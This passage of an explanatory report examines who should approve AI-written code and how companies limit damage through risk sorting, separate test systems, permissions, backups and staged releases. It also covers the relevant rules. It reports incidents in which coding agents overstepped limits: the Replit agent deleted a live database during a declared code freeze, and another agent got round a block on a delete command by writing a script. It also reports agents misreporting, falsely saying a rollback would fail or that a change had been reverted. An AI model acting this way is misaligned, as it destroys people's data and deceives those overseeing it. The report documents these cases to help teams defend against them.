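| Half an hour on the 40 riskiest | At least 12 | At least 7 |

Sorting nearly doubles the number of flaws found with ten hours to spare, but it leaves up to 13 flawed changes for other checks to catch.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through a similar squeeze. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers, who keep the company anonymous, analyzed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the reported shares work out roughly like this:

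| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People still reviewed code and commented on more changes than before, but most of the extra changes were approved without comment or got no human review. AI reviewers handled much of the rest, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if approval were becoming a formality, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

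In public projects, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. Growing use of AI therefore doesn't always mean less human review, although these figures don't measure how careful the reviews were.

### Who decides what is risky

Sorting moves the most important judgment to an earlier point, where a non-expert may be the one making it. The product manager would probably describe the invoice page as a new screen that only displays information, and label it low risk. If the labels are no better than chance, the 40 changes sent for review will contain about four of the 20 flawed ones, and the engineers will find two or three. That is worse than ignoring the labels and giving every change nine minutes. In general:

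*share of flaws found = share that reach an expert × share the expert finds*

A better engineer improves only the last number.

An AI would probably assign risk levels better than the manager, but it can repeat the author's mistake. If it also assumed that the login system already protects invoices, it could call the page safe for the same reason. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes fast and slow review lanes based on an AI's risk analysis. It notes that a dangerous change labeled low-risk could skip rigorous review, and recommends checking the routing decisions.

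A safer approach is for an engineer to write the rules in advance, based on what a change touches. Anything that reads or changes payments, logins or personal data goes to an expert. The invoice page gets a full review because it reads the invoices table, however its author describes it. Non-experts and AI can still help if they are allowed to raise a change's risk level but not lower it. The ten spare hours are enough to check a random 20 of the 160 low-risk changes each week. If one turns out to be dangerous, an engineer can correct the rule that classed it as low-risk.

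Meta combines several of these methods in a system called RADAR, which has merged more than 331,000 changes. Fixed rules exclude some code, including code covered by financial-reporting law. The risk model must then score the change as low risk, and an AI reviewer must classify all its edits as safe kinds with high confidence. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, but the limit is 50% for some automated jobs with a good record. Changes that fail any step go to a human reviewer.

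Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted, or undone, a third as often as other changes, and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR picks the safest changes, so they would have caused fewer incidents anyway. The figures are good evidence that Meta can recognize low-risk changes, which is what the company with 30 hours needs to do, but they don't show what human review would have added.

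Meta also restricts whose changes qualify. Authors must belong to a team rotation that responds to outages, and they must either have an engineering or data role or have made more than ten changes in the past year. A product manager could meet the ten-change rule without understanding the code. The outage duty is a better test because it at least means the author's team has to deal with the consequences.

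### What reviewers want before they start

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) draws on Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners to examine how reviewers decide which AI-written changes to spend time on. Since AI-written changes became common, 78% have had more pull requests to review. Most don't reject AI-written work outright, but they want some evidence before they start reviewing. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, 57% want a clear description, and 42% want to know that a particular person will maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, cited by 65%, is a vague AI-written description.

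Respondents also sort changes by risk themselves. The table shows how many said they would be likely to accept a change without further explanation once its automated checks had passed.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Logins and other security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

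The type of change matters far more than who wrote it, except when someone reorganizes code, because reviewers then have to trust that nothing else changed. The gap between human and AI authors is probably exaggerated, because the question about AI authors always came second and its wording stressed the need for a human explanation more.

"Reviewability debt" is the paper's term for the work that a poorly prepared change leaves to others. If the submitter doesn't work out what the change is for, test it and agree to maintain it, the reviewer must. Of 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described this kind of strain, including one who felt like "a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

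The product manager can take on some of that work by attaching the ownership rule and the result of the two-customer test, which would let the engineer get much more done in the half hour. But the manager can't credibly promise to maintain the code, so an engineer has to agree to maintain it before the merge. Respondents had similar ideas when asked for a new team rule. Of 171 usable answers, 33% proposed requiring evidence suited to the type of change, and 15% proposed sending risky changes to a specialist or other responsible person. These are stated preferences, and many respondents came from open-source projects, where they can turn away a stranger more easily than an engineer can turn away a colleague.

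### Who repairs what gets through

Senior engineers may lose review time to repairs, which would shrink the 30 hours further. The most quoted figures come from New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), based on a Hanover Research survey of 200 US technology managers and executives. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems. In the survey, 86% said senior staff were spending more time fixing code than a year earlier, and 78% reported more production incidents. The survey also found that 82% had had at least one production problem with AI-generated code in the previous six months, and 62% said their teams often or always trust such code enough to ship it without checking it line by line.

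The survey recorded managers' impressions and didn't measure anyone's hours. "Production problem" covers everything from security vulnerabilities to compliance issues, and there is no equivalent figure for human-written code. Many companies would probably report at least one such problem in any six months. New Relic also claims that AI-generated code introduces 1.7 times as many "critical runtime issues", but it links to CodeRabbit's study, which counted issues in pull requests rather than failures in live systems.

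*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured repairs more directly, by checking whether a later pull request fixed a fault in a merged one within 30 days. In popular open-source projects in 2025, such fixes followed 3.7% of agent-written changes and 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. An AI judge identified most of the fixes, and a manual check found that about 90% of its identifications were correct.

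The agent that wrote the faulty change also opened 70% of the fixes, and people opened 27%, so it seems less certain that senior engineers are left to fix AI's mistakes. But somebody may still have had to notice the fault, tell the agent to fix it and review the result, and the study didn't measure that time.

The choice of measure also affects which agents look worst. OpenAI's Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data. But in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of 26,283 merged pull requests, projects reverted Codex's changes at about half the rate of human changes. They reverted changes by another agent, Devin, at about 1.3 times the human rate, and the rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate. A project may revert a change that does serious damage but patch one with a smaller fault, so a low revert rate doesn't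 mean that an agent's changes need few fixes.

### Reviewing skill needs practice

Agarwal and colleagues give reasons to doubt the capacity calculation's assumption that half an hour of a senior engineer's time will be as valuable in five years as it is now. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, analyzed 3,100 of them with AI, and used the arguments they found to build a theory of how AI affects review.

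Part of the theory is a vicious circle in which more code leads to quicker, shallower reviews. Engineers who skim learn less about the system and get less practice at finding faults, so their next reviews are worse. They also write less code, which weakens the skill that reviewing depends on. Junior engineers lose the detailed comments that used to teach them. One practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" So a company could keep its sign-off rule and its list of code owners while the owners gradually became non-expert approvers.

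This is plausible but untested. The sources are people's public opinions, some from companies with products to sell, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as claims for others to test. Some of the practitioners also argue that AI can improve reviewers' work by handling routine faults and leaving more time for design. Sorting changes by risk would preserve skill if engineers used the time saved for careful reading, but juniors might never see the difficult changes unless someone deliberately included them.

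### Does expert review reduce defects after release?

The evidence that qualified reviewers reduce later defects is weaker than the universal use of code review suggests. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) covers research that found defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. This supports sending changes to people who know the code. But the paper also reports that one finding about code review and software quality didn't hold consistently in a company's private code.

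*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis from an influential earlier study, using the original data and data from Google's Chrome browser, but could not reproduce the finding that participation in review affected the number of defects after release. Knowing how a part of the program had been reviewed barely improved predictions of its defects. Its past defects, size and number of authors were much better predictors. *The End of Code Review* cites a study at Microsoft that concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep faults in logic, and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

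Reviews catch some serious faults. In Google's Chromium OS project, where review is mandatory, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 239 security defects that escaped. These two counts can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because they come from different records and the search for successful reviews relied on keywords.

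All of this research comes from observing ordinary projects, so cause and effect are hard to separate. If teams give dangerous code to their best reviewers, those reviewers will be associated with more defects even if they prevent many. If well-run teams both review carefully and test thoroughly, the benefits of testing will look like benefits of review. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) notes that files with a history of defects often receive less rigorous review than clean ones, so in many projects experts may not have been reviewing the files that needed them.

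In a recent case described by He and colleagues, human review declined at a company, but the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but AI review expanded at the same time, and the revert rate doesn't include faults that nobody has noticed. For example, the invoice page could leak data for months without anyone noticing and reverting the change.

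None of these studies compared expert and non-expert approvers on the same AI-written changes. Judging by Braz and colleagues' experiments, a company should ask its code owners a specific question, such as "Who can open this invoice?", instead of only asking them to approve the change.

### How much should engineers still review?

Some practitioners want a qualified person to read every change. Their best argument is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are dangerous, as the missing condition on the invoice page shows. They also value review because it gives code an owner. One of Agarwal and colleagues' sources wrote that when no human has reviewed the logic deeply, "nobody owns it". The position is consistent only if the company merges no more changes than its engineers can read. With 30 hours, that means merging 60 changes a week and leaving the other 140 in the queue,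 which may be the right choice for software that controls medical equipment. If a company requires expert approval for all 200 without adding reviewers, engineers will have an average of nine minutes for each change.

Others argue that reading code no longer scales, and that engineers should review specifications and tests instead. An engineer could check a one-page list of who may see which records much faster than 20 pages of code, and tests could then enforce each rule on every later change. Reviewing the specification still requires an expert, since a product manager can approve an incomplete specification as readily as incomplete code. Agarwal and colleagues also expect engineers who review only intentions and results to lose their understanding of the code. One practitioner wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." A manager who clicks through the preview is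 also judging the result without reviewing how it was made.

A more limited proposal is to let anyone approve changes in low-risk areas and keep expert sign-off for the rest. This suits work in which the non-engineer is the expert, such as the translations at epilot, although engineers there still merge every change. It also makes the best use of engineers' time, because each change that can safely skip review frees half an hour for one that needs it. The boundary has to be enforced technically, so that a change to a translation file cannot also alter the billing code. It also needs regular checks, because the risk of an area can change. A marketing manager can reasonably approve their own work on an internal dashboard with no sensitive data, but not once the dashboard is connected to the customer database.

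## What limits the damage once a bad change has been approved?

In the example of the overstretched engineers, sorting changes by risk still left up to 13 flawed changes a week undetected. A company can limit the damage such changes do after release, and most methods don't require anyone to judge the code. These methods work well against deletions and faults that visibly break something, but they do little for the invoice page.

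### Separate test and live systems

A test system is a separate copy of a program with its own passwords and its own database of invented customers. If an agent deletes every invoice there, the real invoices are unaffected, and someone spends an hour setting the test system up again. This protection disappears if the test system connects to the live database.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent and no developer. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

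Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as chat instructions, which the platform did not enforce. Neither the app nor the agent's messages showed him that the preview and the live app shared one database, and SaaStr says the team never imagined that they did. With a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

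The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data anyway, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described the rollback feature. A non-expert should therefore read the vendor's instructions for restoring an app before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the agent that deleted the data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of the cause.

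Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Within days, the company began separating test and live databases, a feature that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. It can usually read the live data through a copy it can't change, so the separation protects against deletion more than against disclosure.

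Changes to the structure of the test database, such as a deleted column, still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a converted copy, and waits for the user's approval. The user is often not an expert, but a warning that a column full of data will be deleted is much easier to judge than code. A user who renames a table and doesn't confirm the new name when Replit asks will still lose the table's data.

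Some older apps stayed exposed for longer. Under Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

### Permissions for agents and their users

*Minimum permissions* means each account can do only what its work requires. To change a button, a designer and the designer's agent need permission only to edit the page and open a pull request. At epilot, the agents had tight limits but the staff did not, so a non-engineer could deploy unreviewed code.

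Broad permissions often do no harm, so the danger can go unnoticed. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran a command on production that deletes an entire table. Both tables were temporary ones that the developer had just created and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the commands as a security incident. The same permissions would have let an agent delete a table of customers. This is one anonymized story, so it doesn't show how common the setup is.

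Blocking particular commands is a weaker control than removing access. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev recalls a social media post about someone who had blocked an agent from using the usual command for deleting files. The agent deleted them with a short Python program instead. The story is secondhand but plausible, because there are too many ways to delete a file to block them all. An agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, whatever command it tries.

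In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started from 16,586 GitHub user reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use, none of which required an attacker. Data loss occurred in 170 of the failures and a security breach in 101. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity. These counts don't measure how often agents cause damage, because they come from complaints and people rarely report sessions that went well.

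Over 65% of the failures happened while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up a system. Those tasks often need broad access, and a non-expert may approve them readily because something is already broken.

Permissions can also limit spending. In one of the reports, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small test dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer noticed only six months later, when a bill for $2,400 arrived for something that should have cost about $30. A spending limit would have stopped this even if nobody knew which database was suitable.

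Companies also need to check that the permissions in their systems match those in their policies. *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026), a case study of a software release process, assigns building, releasing and holding passwords to three separate roles. But the separation exists only in the records, because the release engineer also has access to the live environment. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, describes such failures as a combination of the model's behavior and the credentials, tools and authority that people gave it. A company can change its agents' credentials, tools and authority whichever model it uses.

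### Backups the agent can't reach

The deletion of Grigorev's course platform, cited earlier as an example of a badly judged permission, is also a well-documented case of failed backups. It involved Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems from written instructions. Grigorev knew the tool well enough to teach it. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of everything it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes whatever is on that list.

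Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter. In February 2026, he was adding a second website to the setup that ran the course platform. Claude Code had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform's state file, which records the infrastructure it manages, was still on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

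While the agent was working, Grigorev copied an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the list of duplicates with the list of live systems. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, and he let it run.

Grigorev approved the suggestion, which was sensible given what he could see. The mistake was in the list, so studying the command wouldn't have helped, but a preview of what it was about to delete would have exposed the problem. Grigorev now reviews such a preview and runs the command himself.

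Several limits were missing. Test and live systems were on the same list, so one command could remove both, and nothing locked the live database against deletion. The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Amazon's cloud support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the data from older courses would have been lost.

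Grigorev has since turned on deletion locks and stores extra backups outside both the database and Terraform. Every night, a job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. The locks only prevent accidents, since anyone with the right credentials can remove them, possibly including an agent. A separate cloud account would be safer. He decided this was too much overhead for one person, which is reasonable for a course platform but would be hard to defend for a company's billing records.

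The nightly restore is worth copying because many teams don't find out whether their backups work until they need them. The release process in *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* takes a snapshot before every database change and does not continue without one. But nobody had yet restored a snapshot, so the paper rates its claim that database changes are reversible as only partly supported.

Some victims recover less than Grigorev did. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. Even a perfect backup lacks everything that happened after it was made. If a shop takes 100,000 orders an hour and loses its database 12 hours after the last backup, restoring that backup still leaves it without its latest 1.2 million orders.

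The same precautions apply outside software. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of editing.

### Releasing a change to a few people first

A *staged release* limits the damage by sending a change to a small share of customers first and widening it only if nothing breaks. Suppose the same shop changes its checkout page, and the new version makes 2% of orders fail. If the shop releases it to everyone, 2,000 orders fail every hour, or 12,000 in six hours. If the shop releases it to 1% of customers first, the new code handles 1,000 orders an hour and 20 of them fail. Stopping after 30 minutes limits the damage to 10 failed orders.

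*failed orders = orders per hour × share of traffic × failure rate × hours*

| | Stopped after 30 minutes | Stopped after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Released to 1% of traffic | 10 | 120 |
| Released to everyone | 1,000 | 12,000 |

The smaller audience cuts the damage by a factor of 100, and the faster response cuts it by a factor of 12. Neither requires anyone to know why the orders fail. Even if the product manager approved the change without reading any of the code, the shop would lose only 10 orders, provided something stopped the release in time.

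*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called the Service Health Checker that helps limit the damage from a bad change. Meta's release system first installs a change on a few machines or in a small region. The checker then compares those machines with similar ones still running the old code, using measurements such as errors, crashes, and memory and processor use. If the new group does worse than the set limits allow, most release systems restore the previous version automatically, while some pause and call an engineer. Comparing the two groups at the same moment avoids many false alarms, because a Monday morning rush affects both.

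Because every new service gets a standard set of these checks, non-expert approvers are protected even if they have never heard of the checker. Most teams never change the standard set, but non-experts can improve it. KL and colleagues encourage teams to add checks for what their service is supposed to do, and a product manager knows, for example, that the number of completed orders shouldn't fall after a change to the checkout page.

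False alarms are the main ongoing problem with automated release checks. When a check keeps stopping good releases, people start to ignore it or ask to delete it. Meta let teams test new limits on 30 days of past data and improved the standard checks. In a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failed checks and found the reported rate nearly right. It is harder to judge how well the system catches bad changes, because KL and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe the number of incidents prevented each year only as "significant".

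A small first stage can also miss rare faults. Suppose 0.5% of the shop's orders normally fail, for example because a card has expired. In 30 minutes, the 1% group places 500 orders, of which two or three would fail anyway. A fault that affects 2% of orders adds 10 more failures, which is easy to notice. A fault that affects 0.1% adds half a failed order on average, so it would almost certainly go unnoticed. Once everyone has the change, that fault ruins 100 orders an hour, or 600 in six hours. Longer stages and larger groups catch rarer faults, but they also expose more customers to faults and delay every later release.

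Rolling back the code doesn't repair the data. If the faulty checkout saved wrong totals, someone still has to find and correct them. A company also shouldn't rely on the agent to undo its own work. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's reports, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a settings file, then falsely claimed to have reverted it. Another addition crashed the live system, which needed an emergency rollback.

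### Amazon's disputed outages

In early March 2026, an outage at Amazon's online shop left many customers unable to check out or see prices. More than 22,000 people reported the problem to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The outage lasted six hours and was one of four serious incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times linked the run of outages to AI, which Amazon publicly disputed. The newspaper and the company had already argued about an earlier disruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

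| | What the Financial Times reported | What Amazon says |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the retail outages | An internal note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Sign-off rule | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | It introduced no such rule |
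| AWS disruption, December 2025 | Engineers let the AI tool Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Someone had misconfigured access, which could happen with any tool |
| Second AWS disruption | AI tools had been involved in another one in recent months | It did not happen at AWS |

The evidence for the first claim is an internal document, which Futurism quotes as referring to "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Someone removed the mention of AI-assisted changes before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Nolan notes that CNBC also saw the internal documents, so the wording is fairly well established. But a line in a draft shows only that somebody at Amazon suspected AI, and the deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

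Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That could count as an AI-assisted change even though AI wrote none of the code, so the note and Amazon's statement can both be accurate. The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. The Financial Times cited an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, while Amazon denies adding any approval requirements for engineers who use AI. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop, which might mean something other than senior sign-off.

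The public accounts don't identify who approved the change in the wiki incident. The engineer could see the advice but apparently couldn't see that its source was out of date. Amazon admits that its systems let the team's mistake have "broader impact than it should have", and the phrase "high blast radius" in the internal note makes a similar point. Amazon doesn't specify which safeguard failed, so it is unclear whether a staged release would have contained the mistake.

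The AWS disruption was much smaller. It affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times, as summarized by GeekWire, reported that it lasted 13 hours and quoted a senior AWS employee who called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable". According to those accounts, engineers had let the agent act without intervention, so they had approved its actions in advance.

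Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and says no customers asked about the interruption. The misconfigured role also fits the newspaper's version, because an agent can delete an environment only if its permissions allow it. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. Still, it responded by requiring peer review for production access, so a second person now reviews the permission rather than the code. That person only has to judge whether someone needs access to a live system, which a competent manager can often do without programming.

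### Why the invoice page gets through

The page that shows customers each other's invoices would get past nearly all of these controls. The test system contains invented invoices, so no real data leaks there and nothing looks wrong. In production, an ordinary minimum-permissions rule would let the page read the invoices table because it needs that table to work. Backups would not help because no data is lost.

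The staged release would not catch this flaw, because requests for other people's invoices would work normally and errors, crashes and memory use would stay the same in both groups. The health checks would pass, no automatic rollback would start, and the company would release the page to everyone.

The first stage also limits the possible damage much less than it did at the checkout, where sending 1% of traffic to the new version caused only 1% of the failed orders that a full release would have. Only 1% of customers can use the faulty page, but any one of them can open every invoice. If the company has 100,000 invoices, a customer's script that requests ten a second can copy them all in under three hours, well before a day-long stage ends.

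Once the company learns about the flaw, it can restore the old version within minutes, which stops further copying but doesn't retrieve the invoices someone has already saved. Shortening the leak is still worthwhile, though the company would probably have to rely on a customer or security researcher to report it, as Wiz did with Moltbook's exposed database.

More specific monitoring could help. The company could raise an alarm when one account opens hundreds of invoices in an hour, or limit how many it can open. Either would catch or slow the script, but not a curious customer who opens only invoice 1042. An alarm for any customer who opens someone else's invoice would catch both. But someone would have to tell the system who owns each invoice, and anyone who thinks of that could add an ownership check to the page itself.

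The most useful limit would be a correct row-level security rule in the database, because it would apply even if the page didn't check who owns an invoice. An engineer would have to write the rule and make sure the page's requests can't bypass it. After that, it would also protect later pages that use the same table, whoever approves them. A company without such a rule should at least record which account opens which invoice, so it can find out whose data leaked.

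## Do laws and standards require a competent approver?

Most laws and standards don't require a competent approver. Laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act set security requirements for products but let the company decide who approves changes to its code. The payment-card industry's standard comes closer by requiring anyone who reviews code by hand to know secure coding, but it still allows someone who can't read code to give the final approval. The clearest requirement is a rule at Britain's Home Office that applies only to its own teams.

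A regulator can fine a company that breaks a law. A contractual standard binds only companies that have agreed to it, and the other party to the contract enforces it. Official advice has no penalty of its own, though a customer can write it into a contract.

### Payment cards: a knowledgeable reviewer and a separate approver

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) covers organizations that handle payment-card data. It is a contractual standard. According to the Compliance Atlas' practitioner guide *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2026), the card brands set the rules, and acquirers, the banks that process merchants' card payments, enforce them through merchant agreements. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024, and the Council says it neither added nor removed requirements.

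Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that an organization writes, or has others write, for its own use. The organization must review this software for vulnerabilities before release and correct what it finds. If people do the review, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions:

- The reviewers must be people other than the code's original author, and must know code-review techniques and secure coding practices.
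- Management must review and approve the change before release.

"Management" here includes anyone who is formally accountable for release control and neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a product manager can qualify. In the council's guidance, management approves "that the code was reviewed", which makes the review harder to bypass. Stanford University has a similar internal policy, under which management approves the results of the code review. A non-expert can do this job reasonably well, because it takes no programming to check that a named engineer reviewed the final version and that someone made the requested corrections.

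Suppose the invoice page is part of a system that handles card data. A payments engineer reviews it, notices the missing ownership check and has it added. A second product manager, who is accountable for releases, then approves the page. This satisfies 6.2.3.1 even though neither product manager can read the code, but only because the engineer reviewed it.

It is less clear whether the manager who wrote the prompt could also give the approval. The requirement excludes the "originating code author" from reviewing the code but doesn't say who that is when an agent writes it. The safer reading treats the person who prompted the agent as the author. Otherwise, the person who most wants the page released could also confirm that its review was adequate.

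The standard also allows automated review instead of manual review. Because 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual reviews, an organization that relies entirely on tools doesn't need a reviewer who knows secure coding. It still needs documented approval from an authorized party under a separate requirement on changes to live systems, but that person doesn't need technical knowledge.

This gap is significant for access-control flaws because widely used scanners tend to miss them, even though the standard requires developers to guard against attacks on access control. An organization could run a scanner, record a clean result, get an authorized manager's approval and release the invoice page with the flaw still in it. Assessors might also miss the flaw, because they examine procedures and change records and interview staff.

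The standard also requires software development staff to be trained in secure design and coding at least once a year. A product manager who builds payment pages with an agent arguably belongs in that group. The council also recommends giving reviewers small amounts of code from applications they know, and monitoring their workload. That advice would help the senior engineer with a dozen pull requests waiting, but it is only listed as good practice, so an exhausted reviewer with the right knowledge still meets the requirement.

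### Official advice

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published advice on vibe coding for anyone in an organization who uses or oversees it. The Centre ties approval to risk, so a non-expert's approval could be enough for a prototype or an internal tool without sensitive data. Its example of higher risk is a login tool that handles secrets or personal information, or supports critical infrastructure. The invoice page is closer to that example, so it needs an approver with technical expertise.

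The Centre also warns that AI tools tend to agree with their users, and that this agreement doesn't prove the code is secure. It recommends neutral questions. For a manager, "Which invoices can a logged-in customer open?" is a better question than "This page is secure, isn't it?" because it doesn't suggest an answer, and the manager can compare the reply with the company's rules. The reply could still be wrong, so the manager should also ask for the test with a second customer's account.

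The main US framework is also advisory. In *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson recommend that an organization decide whether people, tools or both should examine its code, then check it against the organization's own secure coding standards. The framework lists peer review and expert reviewers as examples, but doesn't require them for every change. A company could therefore follow it while a non-expert gives the final approval, provided the examination itself is sound.

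NIST, the US standards agency that publishes the framework, is revising it. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) came out as a draft for comment that December, and version 1.1 was still the final version in May 2026. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* also describes a supplement on generative AI, but its additions concern the development of AI models rather than AI-written code.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more worried about AI-written code but puts less emphasis on the approver. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* summarizes a March 2026 blog post by the NCSC's Dave Chismon, who argued that AI-generated code currently poses "intolerable risks for many organizations". Chismon suggested safeguards including coding tools that produce secure code by default, AI review of all code, strict limits on what code can do, and hosting that contains the damage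 from bad code. The summary doesn't mention a qualified person approving each change.

This approach works even when nobody competent reads the code, which is common. The Record reports that the NCSC also warned about vulnerable systems going live because the people behind them tolerate too much risk. Technical limits could protect those people from some of their own decisions, though most such limits would not stop the invoice page from leaking data.

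Britain and Canada have also issued a voluntary code of practice for software vendors. It contains 14 principles, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on software security code of practice*. The code isn't intended for a company that builds an invoice page for its own customers and doesn't sell software.

### Stricter rules inside the British government

*AI Insights*, the British government's guidance for its own developers (updated December 2025), tells them to accept only code changes they understand and to take sole responsibility for them. At least one other person must review a change before it joins the main code. Under this guidance, the product manager should not submit the invoice page. But a junior engineer who believes they understand the database instruction could submit it in good faith, and the guidance doesn't specify what the other reviewer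 has to know.

The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a March 2026 standard for the department's engineers, is more demanding. It requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it reaches production. The approver must be human, and the standard treats AI systems as tools, not team members. Engineers must also label AI-assisted changes and be able to show how someone reviewed and approved them.

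The product manager's approval would clearly fail this test. The Home Office doesn't define "suitably qualified", so a team still has to decide whether, for example, an engineer who knows payments is qualified to approve a change to logins. That flexibility is sensible because the expertise needed depends on the change, but a team under pressure could interpret the term loosely. The standard also makes teams responsible for understanding what they run, so they can't meet it just by recording the right person's name.

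### What EU law requires of the product

The Cyber Resilience Act legally binds manufacturers whose hardware or software is on the EU market and can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and, where relevant to those risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and protect it from unauthorized access. They must also test and review its security regularly.

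None of these duties specifies who must approve a code change. A manufacturer could let a product manager approve every change without breaking the Act, provided it met the security requirements some other way. Manufacturers remain responsible for an insecure product even if an expert approved the code. That responsibility gives them a good reason to use competent reviewers, particularly as fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

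Since September 11, 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, starting with an early warning within 24 hours of learning about them. Most of its other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

The invoice page may fall outside the Act, which generally doesn't treat an ordinary website as a product. The Act could cover the page if the company sells a billing app that can't work without the page's server code. In either case, if the invoices contain personal data, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies and requires security appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't specify who must approve code either.

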